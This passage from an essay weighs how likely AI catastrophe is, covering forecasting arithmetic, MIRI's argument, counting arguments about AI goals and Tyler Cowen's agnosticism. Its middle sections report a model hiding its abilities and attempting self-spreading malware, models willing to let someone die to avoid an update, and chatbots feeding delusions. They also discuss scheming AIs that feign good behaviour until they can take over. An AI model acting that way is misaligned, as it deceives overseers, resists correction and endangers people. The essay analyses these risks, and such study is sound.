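| 3 on benign, 5 on catastrophe | 76.5% | 20.4% | 3.1% | 6.7 to 1 | 13% |
| 30 on benign, 50 on catastrophe | 97.0% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 6.7 to 1 | 13% |

In the last row, a forecaster can truthfully say that an AI catastrophe has less than a 0.5% chance of happening, while also thinking it has a 13% chance if transformative AI arrives.

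The cancellation assumes that the doubt falls evenly on every kind of transformative AI. Suppose such AI is equally likely to arrive in a sudden leap or gradually, and that the risk of catastrophe is 35% after a leap and 5% after a gradual arrival. The average is 20%, as before. If the forecaster then decides that leaps in particular are hard to believe, and makes them a tenth as likely as gradual arrival, the conditional risk falls to about 8%. Arguments like Thorstad's could legitimately lower the conditional risk in this way, but only by giving reasons to expect one kind of arrival over another. Strangeness alone isn't such a reason, because a gradual arrival of transformative AI would also be new.

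### Doubting the argument

A more careful skeptic might say that the argument for catastrophe may look sound, but arguments with bizarre conclusions often contain a mistake nobody has spotted, so we shouldn't take its conclusion at face value. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for such mistakes, though in reassuring arguments rather than alarming ones. Its main example is the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

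If a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure is only as good as the report. Ord and colleagues write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X, assuming A) × P(A) + P(X, assuming not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second half of the formula, which covers the case where the argument is wrong.

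Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The designers of the bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the decay of one of the particles involved.

The formula works for alarming arguments too, and as Ord and colleagues point out, doubt then pulls an extremely high estimate down. How far down depends on the fallback estimate, which is the probability one returns to when an argument proves unreliable. Suppose an argument implies an 80% chance of catastrophe, assuming transformative AI, and a reader thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is sound. With a fallback of 0.1%, the calculation is:

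0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 8.09%

A fallback of 10% gives 17%, and a fallback of 50% gives 53%. The readers in all three cases give the argument the same low weight. They give the fallback nine times as much, so most of their disagreement would be about the fallback, although they might spend all their time discussing the argument.

The first result, 8%, is higher than many skeptics would expect from a reader who mostly rejects the argument and otherwise puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. To get as low as 0.12% with the same estimate otherwise, the reader would have to give the argument only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being sound. Such confidence is hard to square with the reader's starting point, that people make mistakes when they reason about strange things.

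A flaw in the argument doesn't make its conclusion false. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* compares the situation to that of a company's head of computer security who thinks the system is almost certainly insecure. Pointing out that this person doesn't fully understand the system wouldn't be reassuring. The essay also describes a case in which every scenario the forecaster can think of points to a 99% chance of disaster, and doubt about the forecaster's own model lowers this to 90%. The nine-point drop comes from particular pieces of good luck, such as regulation that delays the technology by ten years, rather than from uncertainty in general.

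The 90% estimate depends on a very high fallback. If the forecaster in that sketch gave the 99% model only half the weight, the fallback would have to be 81% for the total to come to 90%. Someone who thinks most surprises would be bad might accept 81%, but that figure needs as much support as the skeptic's 0.1%.

### A fallback for the right world

The 80% in this example assumes transformative AI, so the fallback must assume it as well. Writing C for catastrophe, the formula in full is:

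P(C, assuming T) = P(C, assuming T and A) × P(A, assuming T) + P(C, assuming T and not A) × P(not A, assuming T)

The fallback, the probability in the second half, is how likely catastrophe would be if transformative AI had arrived and this particular argument about its dangers had failed. A figure based on how rarely anything has threatened the whole of humanity measures something different, just as Alice's 90% applied to afternoons without a late meeting.

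A commenter on *Uncertainty about the future* falls back on the record of earlier technologies, arguing that AI should be fine because nearly all the technologies people have made for profit have turned out somewhere between tolerable and very good. But none of those technologies could outthink the people who made it. The record may still be useful evidence, but only if someone can explain why it should hold for machines that can.

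An overall forecast of catastrophe is also the wrong fallback, because it already includes doubt about whether transformative AI will arrive. If a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance and, before hearing the argument, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it comes, the overall risk is 1%. The right fallback is 10%, which leads to a conditional risk of 17% and an overall risk of 1.7%. Using 1% instead gives a conditional risk of 8.9% and an overall risk of 0.9%. This counts the doubt about arrival twice and nearly halves the conditional risk, even though that doubt has no bearing on whether the machines would be dangerous.

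### News about arrival

In November 2026 some prominent forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive changed sharply or openly conflicted. Earlier that year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and possibly as soon as 2027, which he called "a wild claim" that he hadn't believed a couple of months before. One reason was that AI had gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Another was that Anthropic's model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February.

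All of this evidence is about when very capable AI will arrive, and almost none of it bears on what would happen next. Patel's change of mind should therefore make him think that both benign and catastrophic futures are more likely in the near term, and that 2030 is less likely to look like the present.

Two weeks later Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which AI keeps finding ways to get more out of the same computer chips and so speeds up its own improvement (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that this loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

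Suppose, for illustration, that both men put the conditional risk of catastrophe at 20%. With a 20% chance of arrival before 2029, the probability of a benign future with such AI is 16% and that of a catastrophic one is 4%. With a 50% chance of arrival, the probabilities are 40% and 10%. Both are two and a half times as large as before, but the odds of a benign future against a catastrophic one are still 4 to 1.

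Their real views about outcomes differ too, but Patel treated that as a separate question about how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would behave toward them, and how reassuring it is that present AIs mostly seem nice. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also keeps the two questions apart. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He also thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

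News about whether transformative AI will arrive matters most to people whose risk forecasts were low because they doubted it would. The two forecasters in the previous section both put the overall risk at 1%, the first because they doubted transformative AI would arrive and the second because they doubted it would cause a catastrophe. If the news leads both to consider its arrival 95% likely, the first has to raise their estimate of the overall risk to nearly 48%, while the second's hardly changes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that anyone who can foresee being more worried when such news comes should be more worried already.

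The date transformative AI arrives can also affect the risk of catastrophe conditional on its arrival. A commenter on the forum post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* argued that if AI surpasses people at all relevant intellectual tasks as soon as 2027, humanity will plausibly be unprepared, and things will more likely than not go very badly. Suppose the risk were 30% if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and 10% if it arrived in 2045. Someone who thought the two dates equally likely would put the conditional risk at 20%, and news that made 2028 three times as likely as 2045 would raise it to 25%. This increase would come entirely from having less time to prepare, not from the strangeness of an early date.

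### Why the odds need not be even

Even if both outcomes are equally strange, they aren't necessarily equally likely. Discounting both equally for strangeness doesn't change their relative odds, so a forecaster who thought one outcome four times as likely as the other would still think so. The two outcomes may also deserve different discounts, for instance if one has closer precedents.

One commenter in the same forum discussion went further, arguing that all bets are off when transformative AI emerges, so human survival shouldn't get special treatment and has a 50% chance. Another replied that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. One could just as well treat every number of survivors as equally likely, from zero up to the population of an intergalactic civilisation, which would make the chance of exactly zero tiny. Or one could give each living person a 50% chance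 of survival, and then about half of humanity would almost certainly survive. The second commenter thought these arguments had the same structure as the 50% argument, but didn't think they were good ones.

Borretti's map has the same problem. It has six endings if superintelligence arrives, so a person who knows nothing about AI might give each a one in six chance, which puts "Classic Doom" at about 17%. But the same person might start at the fork where people either succeed or fail in giving the AI their values, and give each side 50%. Failure leads to a second fork, between a fatal result and a survivable one. Even chances there put "Classic Doom" at 25%, although the person has learned nothing new about AI.

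## The view that lasting human control is the stranger outcome

Some people accept that both futures are unprecedented but think catastrophe is much more likely. They believe transformative AI could turn out in many ways, and that hardly any of them would leave people alive and in charge. On this view, the claim that humans will stay in control is the one that needs special evidence, so any discount for weirdness should lower the probability of the good future.

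Wesley told Blake on their video call that things could go many ways and that "very few of them leave humans alive". Rosenberg and colleagues found similar reasoning among other concerned participants, who tended to list what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Teshi, one of them, called this "default-failure" reasoning. Skeptics tended to list what would have to go wrong.

Above all, developers would have to find goals for AI that people could live with, and a reliable way to instil them. Riley described the preservation of human civilisation and its autonomy as a "very narrow and delicate target". Stella pointed out that many competent people had worked on the technical problem with little progress, and doubted that an AI trained on human data would end up with human motives. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal, and a network that imitates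 people may likewise work quite differently inside. The difference might only show in unfamiliar situations. Xander asked why a superintelligence would leave people in control of the Earth's resources during its early expansion, when it would need those resources most.

Teshi put the chance of extinction at around 60% without relying on a specific story of how it would happen. Teshi expected people to lose control to a much more capable AI, as other mammals have lost it to humans.

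Answers to one of the study's questions show how much the concerned participants' forecasts depend on the problem of goals. Participants imagined that by 2030 there was a theoretical solution to alignment, and that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed it should work. The median concerned participant would then lower their probability of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change their forecast. Both gave such a solution only a 5% chance. The concerned team would have chosen the experts who judged the solution, so the large drop may partly reflect trust in those experts.

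Most of the concerned group didn't consider survival extraordinary. Their final median forecast was a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, as the study narrowly defined it. The case that survival would be surprising has to come from other sources.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the alignment of superintelligent AI for two decades. *The Problem*, a shorter MIRI essay from the same year, makes a similar argument. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

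The argument starts from the claim that to finish a long, difficult task, a system has to notice obstacles, change its plans and keep going. The chess program Stockfish does this within a game without needing feelings or desires, and no opponent can persuade it to go easy. But a system that pursued a real-world goal this persistently would also have reason to resist people who tried to change the goal or switch the system off, since either would stop it from succeeding.

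The argument's next step is that the AI's goal probably won't be the one its developers wanted. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting a huge network until its behaviour scores well, not by writing in a goal, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…*, an answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks or some mixture of these. Nobody can tell which while it is painting the barn, but if it became much cleverer, each motive could lead it to do something different.

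Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with evolution, which "trained" early humans to reproduce. People did reproduce, but when they invented sperm and egg banks, few rushed to have hundreds of offspring. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of almost 22,000 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

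The comparison with evolution leaves out the important fact that nobody checked and corrected what humans wanted as they evolved. A breeder who keeps choosing the gentlest dogs does get gentler dogs, and developers can correct a network far more often than a breeder can. But breeders start with an animal they understand fairly well.

The next step in the argument is that wrong goals would be deadly. By instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any goal would gather resources, including some that people need to live. People could also threaten an AI by building a rival to it. Even an AI with nothing to fear from us might make the planet uninhabitable with the waste heat from its construction projects. Trade wouldn't protect us for long because, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*, humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Similarly, people stopped needing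 horses for most work once they had cars, and they made many of the surplus horses into glue.

Finally, the more capable side wins. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, fast enough to do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but they could plan around many of the delays. They could also behave well until they were sure of winning. Developers therefore couldn't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see whether it would, and they might be unable to recover from their first serious mistake.

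These steps concern what happens after very capable AI arrives, so they bear on the conditional odds. But the last two are frightening only if the AI's goals go wrong. An AI that cared about people would also want resources and usually get its way, to our benefit. The figure above 90% also assumes something like today's methods. MIRI thinks researchers might eventually solve alignment, possibly after several generations of work, and wants a worldwide halt until then. It therefore claims that a benign future with superintelligence would be extraordinary if companies build it soon, which is narrower than claiming that such a future would be extraordinary however it came about.

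### What today's models can tell us

AI companies already train their models to be helpful, and the models mostly are. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, that an AI with strange motives would also be helpful in ordinary situations, so they look at how models behave in unusual ones. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 hid its abilities and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a test Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models were willing to let someone die to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were. Chatbots have also encouraged users' delusions, even though the same chatbots say, when asked, that this is harmful.

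The chatbots are the best of these examples. They show that a model can know what good behaviour is and still behave badly, against its developer's wishes. But a model that behaves badly in unusual cases may still have mostly decent motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn that lessons from current models may not carry over to superintelligence. If so, the chatbots' bad behaviour is also weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

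Experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025) point the other way. Language models tuned to write flawed code also began to declare themselves Nazis and misbehave in other ways. If bad traits come as a bundle, good ones may as well, and developers might not have to instil each separately. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a minor positive update, useful mainly for AIs too weak to be dangerous. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to their book, objects that they never present a theory that data could prove false. That seems a fair worry about any argument that gives little weight to good behaviour and a lot to bad. Still, an untestable argument can be correct, and the evidence people most want, about how a superintelligence behaves when it could take over, may come too late to use.

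### Counting goals

Much of the case rests on MIRI's claim that "most possible goals" a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. MIRI argues that not knowing which goal it will have should therefore not reassure us. Assuming even odds because the outcome will be either good or bad is like assuming a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose.

This is a good answer to anyone who gives survival a 50% chance simply because there are two outcomes. But lottery tickets are equally likely to win because the organisers make sure of it. An AI's goal comes out of training, which favours some results over others. For a finite list of goals, the odds have two parts:

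odds of a safe goal = (number of safe goals ÷ number of unsafe goals) × (average chance of a given safe goal ÷ average chance of a given unsafe goal)

Suppose that one possible goal in 1,000 is safe. If training picked a goal at random, the chance of a safe one would be 0.1%. If training were 1,000 times as likely to produce the safe goal as any particular unsafe one, the chance would be about 50%, and at 100,000 times it would be 99%. We can use the share of possible goals that are safe to calculate how strongly training must favor them to make a safe goal likely, but not how strongly it actually does.

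Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to a related argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), about AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith thought a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme in this way, and he put the chance of scheming at 25% if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to do it.

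Belrose and Pope showed that the same kind of counting would predict that AI can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers of up to four digits. A vast number of rules fit those 992 answers but get other sums wrong. Among all the rules that fit, the share that would get even half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard software to calculate. The network still learned to add. Bad networks can exist, since other researchers deliberately made some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

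So training is nothing like a blind draw. Belrose and Pope go further and deny that an AI has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. They treat goals as a description of patterns in what the AI does, and they think an AI that has learned from good behaviour has good goals in every sense that matters. They accept that which patterns an AI will follow in unfamiliar situations is an open question. But those are the situations Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, so redescribing goals as behaviour does little to resolve the disagreement.

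Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument can't support such a low number, because refuting an argument for scheming only returns us to the estimate we would have made without it. They also give separate reasons for a low estimate. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. This is some evidence against scheming, but it seems like weak support for a figure of 0.1%. Catastrophe also doesn't require scheming, since people could lose control to an AI whose bad goals were visible all along if they had come to depend on it.

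### The best reply

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and other defenders of the argument proposed counting the settings of a network's internal numbers instead of the rules it might follow. Many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Addition is a simple rule, so this count correctly predicts that the network will learn it. The question for AI safety is then whether the goals that training most easily produces are also good for people.

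Steven Byrnes argued in the same discussion that they probably aren't. An AI that can plan far ahead and knows it is in training could have nearly any goal and still give the right answers, because doing so protects the goal. Good results in training would then be weak evidence about its goal. A recipe for pursuing "whatever goal happens to be here" is also shorter than one that spells out helpfulness, so simplicity doesn't obviously favour helpfulness.

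Byrnes's reply is the strongest, but it assumes that the AI has these abilities before training has settled its goals. If the AI acquired a decent goal first, the same reasoning would lead it to protect that goal. Another participant in the discussion described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which an AI played a video game where the coin was always at the far right. The AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. But when the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of training games, it learned to collect the coin, although countless odder rules would also have fitted. Byrnes pointed out that such a system is far too simple to scheme, but granted that counting would be negligible evidence of doom if scheming weren't a serious possibility for other reasons. So the disagreement is largely about how capable AIs develop, which counting can't resolve.

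*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone says how the goal is chosen. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if you choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if you choose a random radius and then a random point along it for the line to cross at right angles, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

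A commenter replied that friendly goals would be very unlikely under almost any reasonable way of choosing goals, unless someone built friendliness into the method. The essayist answered that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a similar comparison with creationists, who calculate that a working protein could hardly arise by chance and conclude that it didn't evolve. The calculation may be correct, but proteins don't arise by blind chance.

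However, evolution selects for legs where they help an animal survive and breed, while AI training rewards what its developers can see and measure. The comparison shows that a rare result can be likely, but not that safety is such a result. The 2026 essay concedes that counting should give us "some evidence". In the commenter's admittedly made-up numbers, a random superintelligence had practically no chance of being friendly, but starting from a model trained on human text raised the chance to about 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%, so nearly all of the final estimate comes from beliefs about training.

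It would be more useful to ask which goals training is likely to produce. *What goals will AIs have?* lists several candidates, including a distorted version of what the developers intended, a desire to score well, and goals such as knowledge or power that were useful during training. Treating these candidates as equally likely would be a mistake for the same reason that counting goals is. But researchers can look for evidence about each one, for instance by checking what a model does when a high score and the developer's wishes conflict.

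### How good "benign" has to be

People who say that a good future is a small target often mean different things by a good future. The least demanding version is mere survival. An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep some of them alive, since that would take very little of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think even this much care is unlikely. If they are wrong, people might survive without keeping control.

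Lasting control requires more than survival does, because people have to keep it year after year. If they had a 1% chance each year of permanently losing control of their machines, they would have only about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. The yearly risk could fall as people learned or as trustworthy AIs helped, but it has to fall somehow for control to last. This is probably the best reason to think that lasting control would be stranger than survival.

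But people could keep control of an AI without giving it perfect values. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith considers AI that follows instructions, including instructions that rule out "rogue" behaviour such as sabotage or copying itself out of its developer's computers. He is fairly optimistic that people could write such instructions. Far more possible AIs seem likely to reliably refrain from a list of actions than to share everything people care about. MIRI would reply that this doesn't help much, because developers can't yet reliably give an AI any particular goal. Obedient AI could also leave a few people in control of everyone else.

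The most demanding standard appears in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, some written with Fin Moorhouse. The series defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "near-best" future as one at least 90% as good. It argues that reaching a near-best future is like sailing to a small, remote island. A society could get rid of its most obvious evils, give people plenty of what they now want, and still fall far short of a near-best future.

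The argument about the small island assumes survival from the start, so it can't support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that survival is unlikely. MacAskill says he doesn't discuss how high the chance of survival is, though he puts it above 80% for this century, counting permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. He thinks that even if we survive, the future would probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we take the figures as 80% and 10%, removing all the remaining risk to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

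The same forecaster can therefore sound optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the standard. The table gives the views of a hypothetical forecaster who assumes that transformative AI arrives.

| What counts as a good outcome | Probability | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Humanity survives and keeps control | 60% | 3 to 2 |
| Humanity reaches a near-best future | 3% | about 1 to 32 |

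This forecaster could truthfully say that the future will almost certainly fall short of near-best. A listener would be badly wrong to take that as a forecast of extinction, because the forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

### Is AI risk the ordinary claim?

Some people think the danger from AI follows so directly from familiar facts that it isn't an extraordinary claim. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* derives it from five "axioms": AI keeps getting better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI, resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI that is smarter than people. The post concludes that belief in safety is the extreme claim.

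A commenter objected that every rational person thinks their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so if that made a claim ordinary, nobody would ever hold an extraordinary one. The objection is right, and it applies equally to the other side. A skeptic could start from the facts that people want to live, customers avoid products that disobey them, governments regulate dangerous technology and engineers learn from failures, and conclude that safety is the ordinary claim. Each side's list of facts sounds like common sense mainly because it omits the facts on the other side's list.

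The five axioms also aren't as simple as they look. AI could keep improving without soon surpassing people. Finite resources lead to conflict only if the AI wants more than people are willing to give it. And the claim that nobody could stop a smarter AI is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. Another commenter doubted the axiom about alignment, since an AI has to respond reasonably well to its users' wishes before anyone will pay for it. That degree of alignment may not be enough for a superintelligence, but the commenter thought this worry depended on superintelligence emerging suddenly rather than through gradual improvements in both ability and alignment.

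The commenter who made the first objection thought the axioms were unnecessary anyway, because most people already believe AI is dangerous and the optimists are the unusual ones. That may be true of public opinion, but a common belief isn't necessarily a probable one. People can also believe AI is dangerous without believing that humans will probably lose control of it.

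## The view that no detailed scenario deserves confidence

Unlike most of the people discussed so far, the economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can know how transformative AI will turn out. He answers confident predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He set out this position in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes.

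Cowen argued that most living Americans have always lived in relative physical safety and without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring such change. Because people who have never lived through it can hardly imagine it, he regarded nearly all reactions to AI as "copes", whether they came from optimists, pessimists or extreme pessimists such as Yudkowsky.

Cowen mainly compared AI with the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what the press would lead to. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps the wars of religion. Cowen thought that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He made similar points about fire and fossil fuels. He thought people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but are bad at predicting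 the rest. He also suspected that long arguments about the future make people gloomier because destruction is easier to describe than a coherent world.

He expected readers to object that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that there is no "ongoing stasis" option, because the calm period is ending whatever anyone does about AI, and that the useful question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He wanted to go ahead with AI, partly because it might help with other existential risks and partly because he preferred American leadership in AI to Chinese. He also supported alignment work and had funded some of it.

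Cowen is right that life as usual doesn't belong in the comparison. But his reply to the objection only addresses whether to go ahead with transformative AI. Even if we have no choice about that, we can still ask how likely catastrophe is.

### Agnosticism about good futures

Radical agnosticism counts against optimistic scenarios too. Amodei's future, in which people live to 150 and almost no one catches an infectious disease, is about as specific as any story of an AI takeover, so Cowen would have to call it unlikely. He seems to accept this, since he called existential risk from AI a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

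In the same post, though, Cowen expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. The two claims are compatible, because he can expect AI to be beneficial without knowing what it will do, just as an investor can expect shares in general to rise over 30 years without knowing which companies will do well. But his expectation is still a forecast about a very broad class of futures. If he can make one, so can someone who expects most futures with transformative AI to go badly, and both need evidence about the class. Cowen's evidence in 2023 was mostly the record of earlier technologies.

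### What Cowen has said since

Cowen was more specific in an interview with Patel published in January 2025. He predicted that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make the economy roughly 22% larger after 40 years than it would otherwise have been. He expected AI to spread slowly because government, healthcare, education and charities make up about half of the American economy and might take 30 years to adapt. He kept to this view even when Patel asked him to imagine billions of extra workers of the highest ability, so he wasn't simply doubting that AI would become very capable.

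Slow change would give people time to correct mistakes, which may explain some of his optimism. But the prediction that change will be slow is still a substantive theory of how AI will affect the world, and people can dispute it like any other. It also leaves open who would be in charge at the end of the 40 years.

In *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)*, Sullivan and Finer (2026) asked Cowen about the risks. He compared the present to the years after the American Revolution, when the country had to write a constitution. He said that people now have to rebuild their world whether they like it or not, and that how well they will do it is "highly uncertain". This sounds like his agnosticism in 2023, but he also said that the theories on which AI kills everyone or puts everyone out of work are not close to being true, and that the eventual result would be "pretty fantastic".

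On loss of control, he answered that "humans have never controlled the world". That is true if control means steering the whole world, since nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or could have called it off. But a benign future, as defined here, requires only that people keep real control over what happens to them. Until now, even the most impersonal markets, states and armies have needed human workers, who could strike, desert or rebel. Machines that did nearly all the work would remove that source of influence.

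Cowen also repeated his claim about stasis in The Free Press in the summer of 2026. He wrote that when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it down significantly, he answered "Not much".

That August, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he challenged worried people to bet on their beliefs by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if the market falls far enough. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm and disaster in which the owner could cash in the options before everyone dies. Few worried people buy them, and he suspected this was because they sense, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

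Cowen was responding to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone, in which case a bet against the market would be worthless. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, similarly reported that most of the investment advice he had received from people concerned about AI safety was bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. If benign and catastrophic futures both begin with a boom, we can't use a rising market to predict which one is coming. Put options would help only in catastrophes that begin with a crash and leave enough time to spend the money. Cowen may be right that most catastrophes would meet both conditions, but that is a generalisation about how catastrophes unfold, the kind he discourages others from making. If the worriers are hypocrites, their hypocrisy is little evidence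 about AI.

So Cowen is still agnostic about the details, but by 2026 he was clearly not agnostic about the direction.

### One scenario and a class of scenarios

Suppose someone writes down 1,000 ways in which transformative AI could lead to catastrophe, no two of which could both happen, and gives each a probability of 0.01%. A reader would be right to doubt every one of these stories. But the probability that one of them comes true is:

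1,000 × 0.01% = 10%

The total depends on the condition that no two of the stories could both happen. It may be much lower if many of them are small variations on one another or could happen together. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 come true in exactly the same circumstances, the total is 0.01%.

Suppose there are also 1,000 benign stories, each with a probability of 0.09%, that make up the other 90%. A second forecaster uses the same stories but swaps the two probabilities, and so gives catastrophe a 90% chance. Both forecasters give every story less than a one in a thousand chance, so both can agree with Cowen that all specific scenarios are unlikely. Yet the first thinks a benign future is nine times as likely as a catastrophic one, and the second thinks the reverse.

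Broad predictions can also succeed where detailed ones are hopeless. Even a thoughtful person in 1450 could not have foreseen Lenin's pamphlets, but they might have guessed that books would become much cheaper and that rulers would find it harder to control what people read.

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to Cowen. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders seeking uranium, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists 100 possibilities and the aliens kill everybody in only one, it doesn't follow that the risk is 1%. Someone else could halve that figure by adding 100 harmless possibilities, such as a religion that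 obliges the aliens to hand out gingerbread cookies. The length of the list depends on how finely its author divides up the possibilities, and the same flaw affects attempts to show that an AI will be dangerous by counting its possible goals.

Alexander admitted he wasn't sure this was Cowen's argument. Cowen never gave a number, and his point may only have been that people trust stories too much. Even so, assigning less probability to the stories means assigning more to other outcomes.

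Suppose the probabilities of a forecaster's stories add up to 100%, and Cowen persuades the forecaster to cut the probability of each story, benign or catastrophic, to a tenth of what it was. That leaves 90% for futures that nobody has described. The overall risk of catastrophe then depends mostly on the risk among those futures, much as it depends on the fallback estimate when an argument proves unreliable, and Cowen's advice doesn't cover that risk.

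### Dividing the probability

Alexander proposed that if you have no idea whether a statement is true, as with "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, a figure he said came from thinking about the question a great deal.

Applied to AI, the rule has the same problem as even chances on Borretti's map, because its answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. But Alexander's demand for an argument doesn't depend on the rule. If Cowen means "unlikely" when he calls catastrophe "distant", he needs a reason beyond ignorance.

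In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell says that confident dismissals of AI risk seem unreasonable to him, for reasons he gave in an earlier defence of "x-risk agnosticism". One could estimate the risk in several ways, such as extrapolating from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, deferring to experts, or judging the arguments directly. An agnostic doesn't know which method is best and should therefore give some weight to each, including those that produce high estimates.

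Suppose three methods put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 40%, and an agnostic gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.56%

More than two thirds of the total comes from the method with the least weight, which is why an agnostic can't easily reach a very low number. Averaging also lowers very high estimates, just as doubt about an alarming argument does.

Chappell leans towards roughly 1% for all existential risks this century, though he says his numbers are more or less made up. To stay at 1%, he could give at most 2.5% weight to a method that implied 40%, which is low for someone who doesn't know which method is best. To estimate the odds conditional on transformative AI, every method would also have to assume transformative AI, and extrapolating from past survival doesn't. Averaging is a sensible way to avoid overconfidence, but the result depends on which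 methods are included and how much weight each one gets, and an agnostic has no obvious way to decide either.

### Declining to give a number

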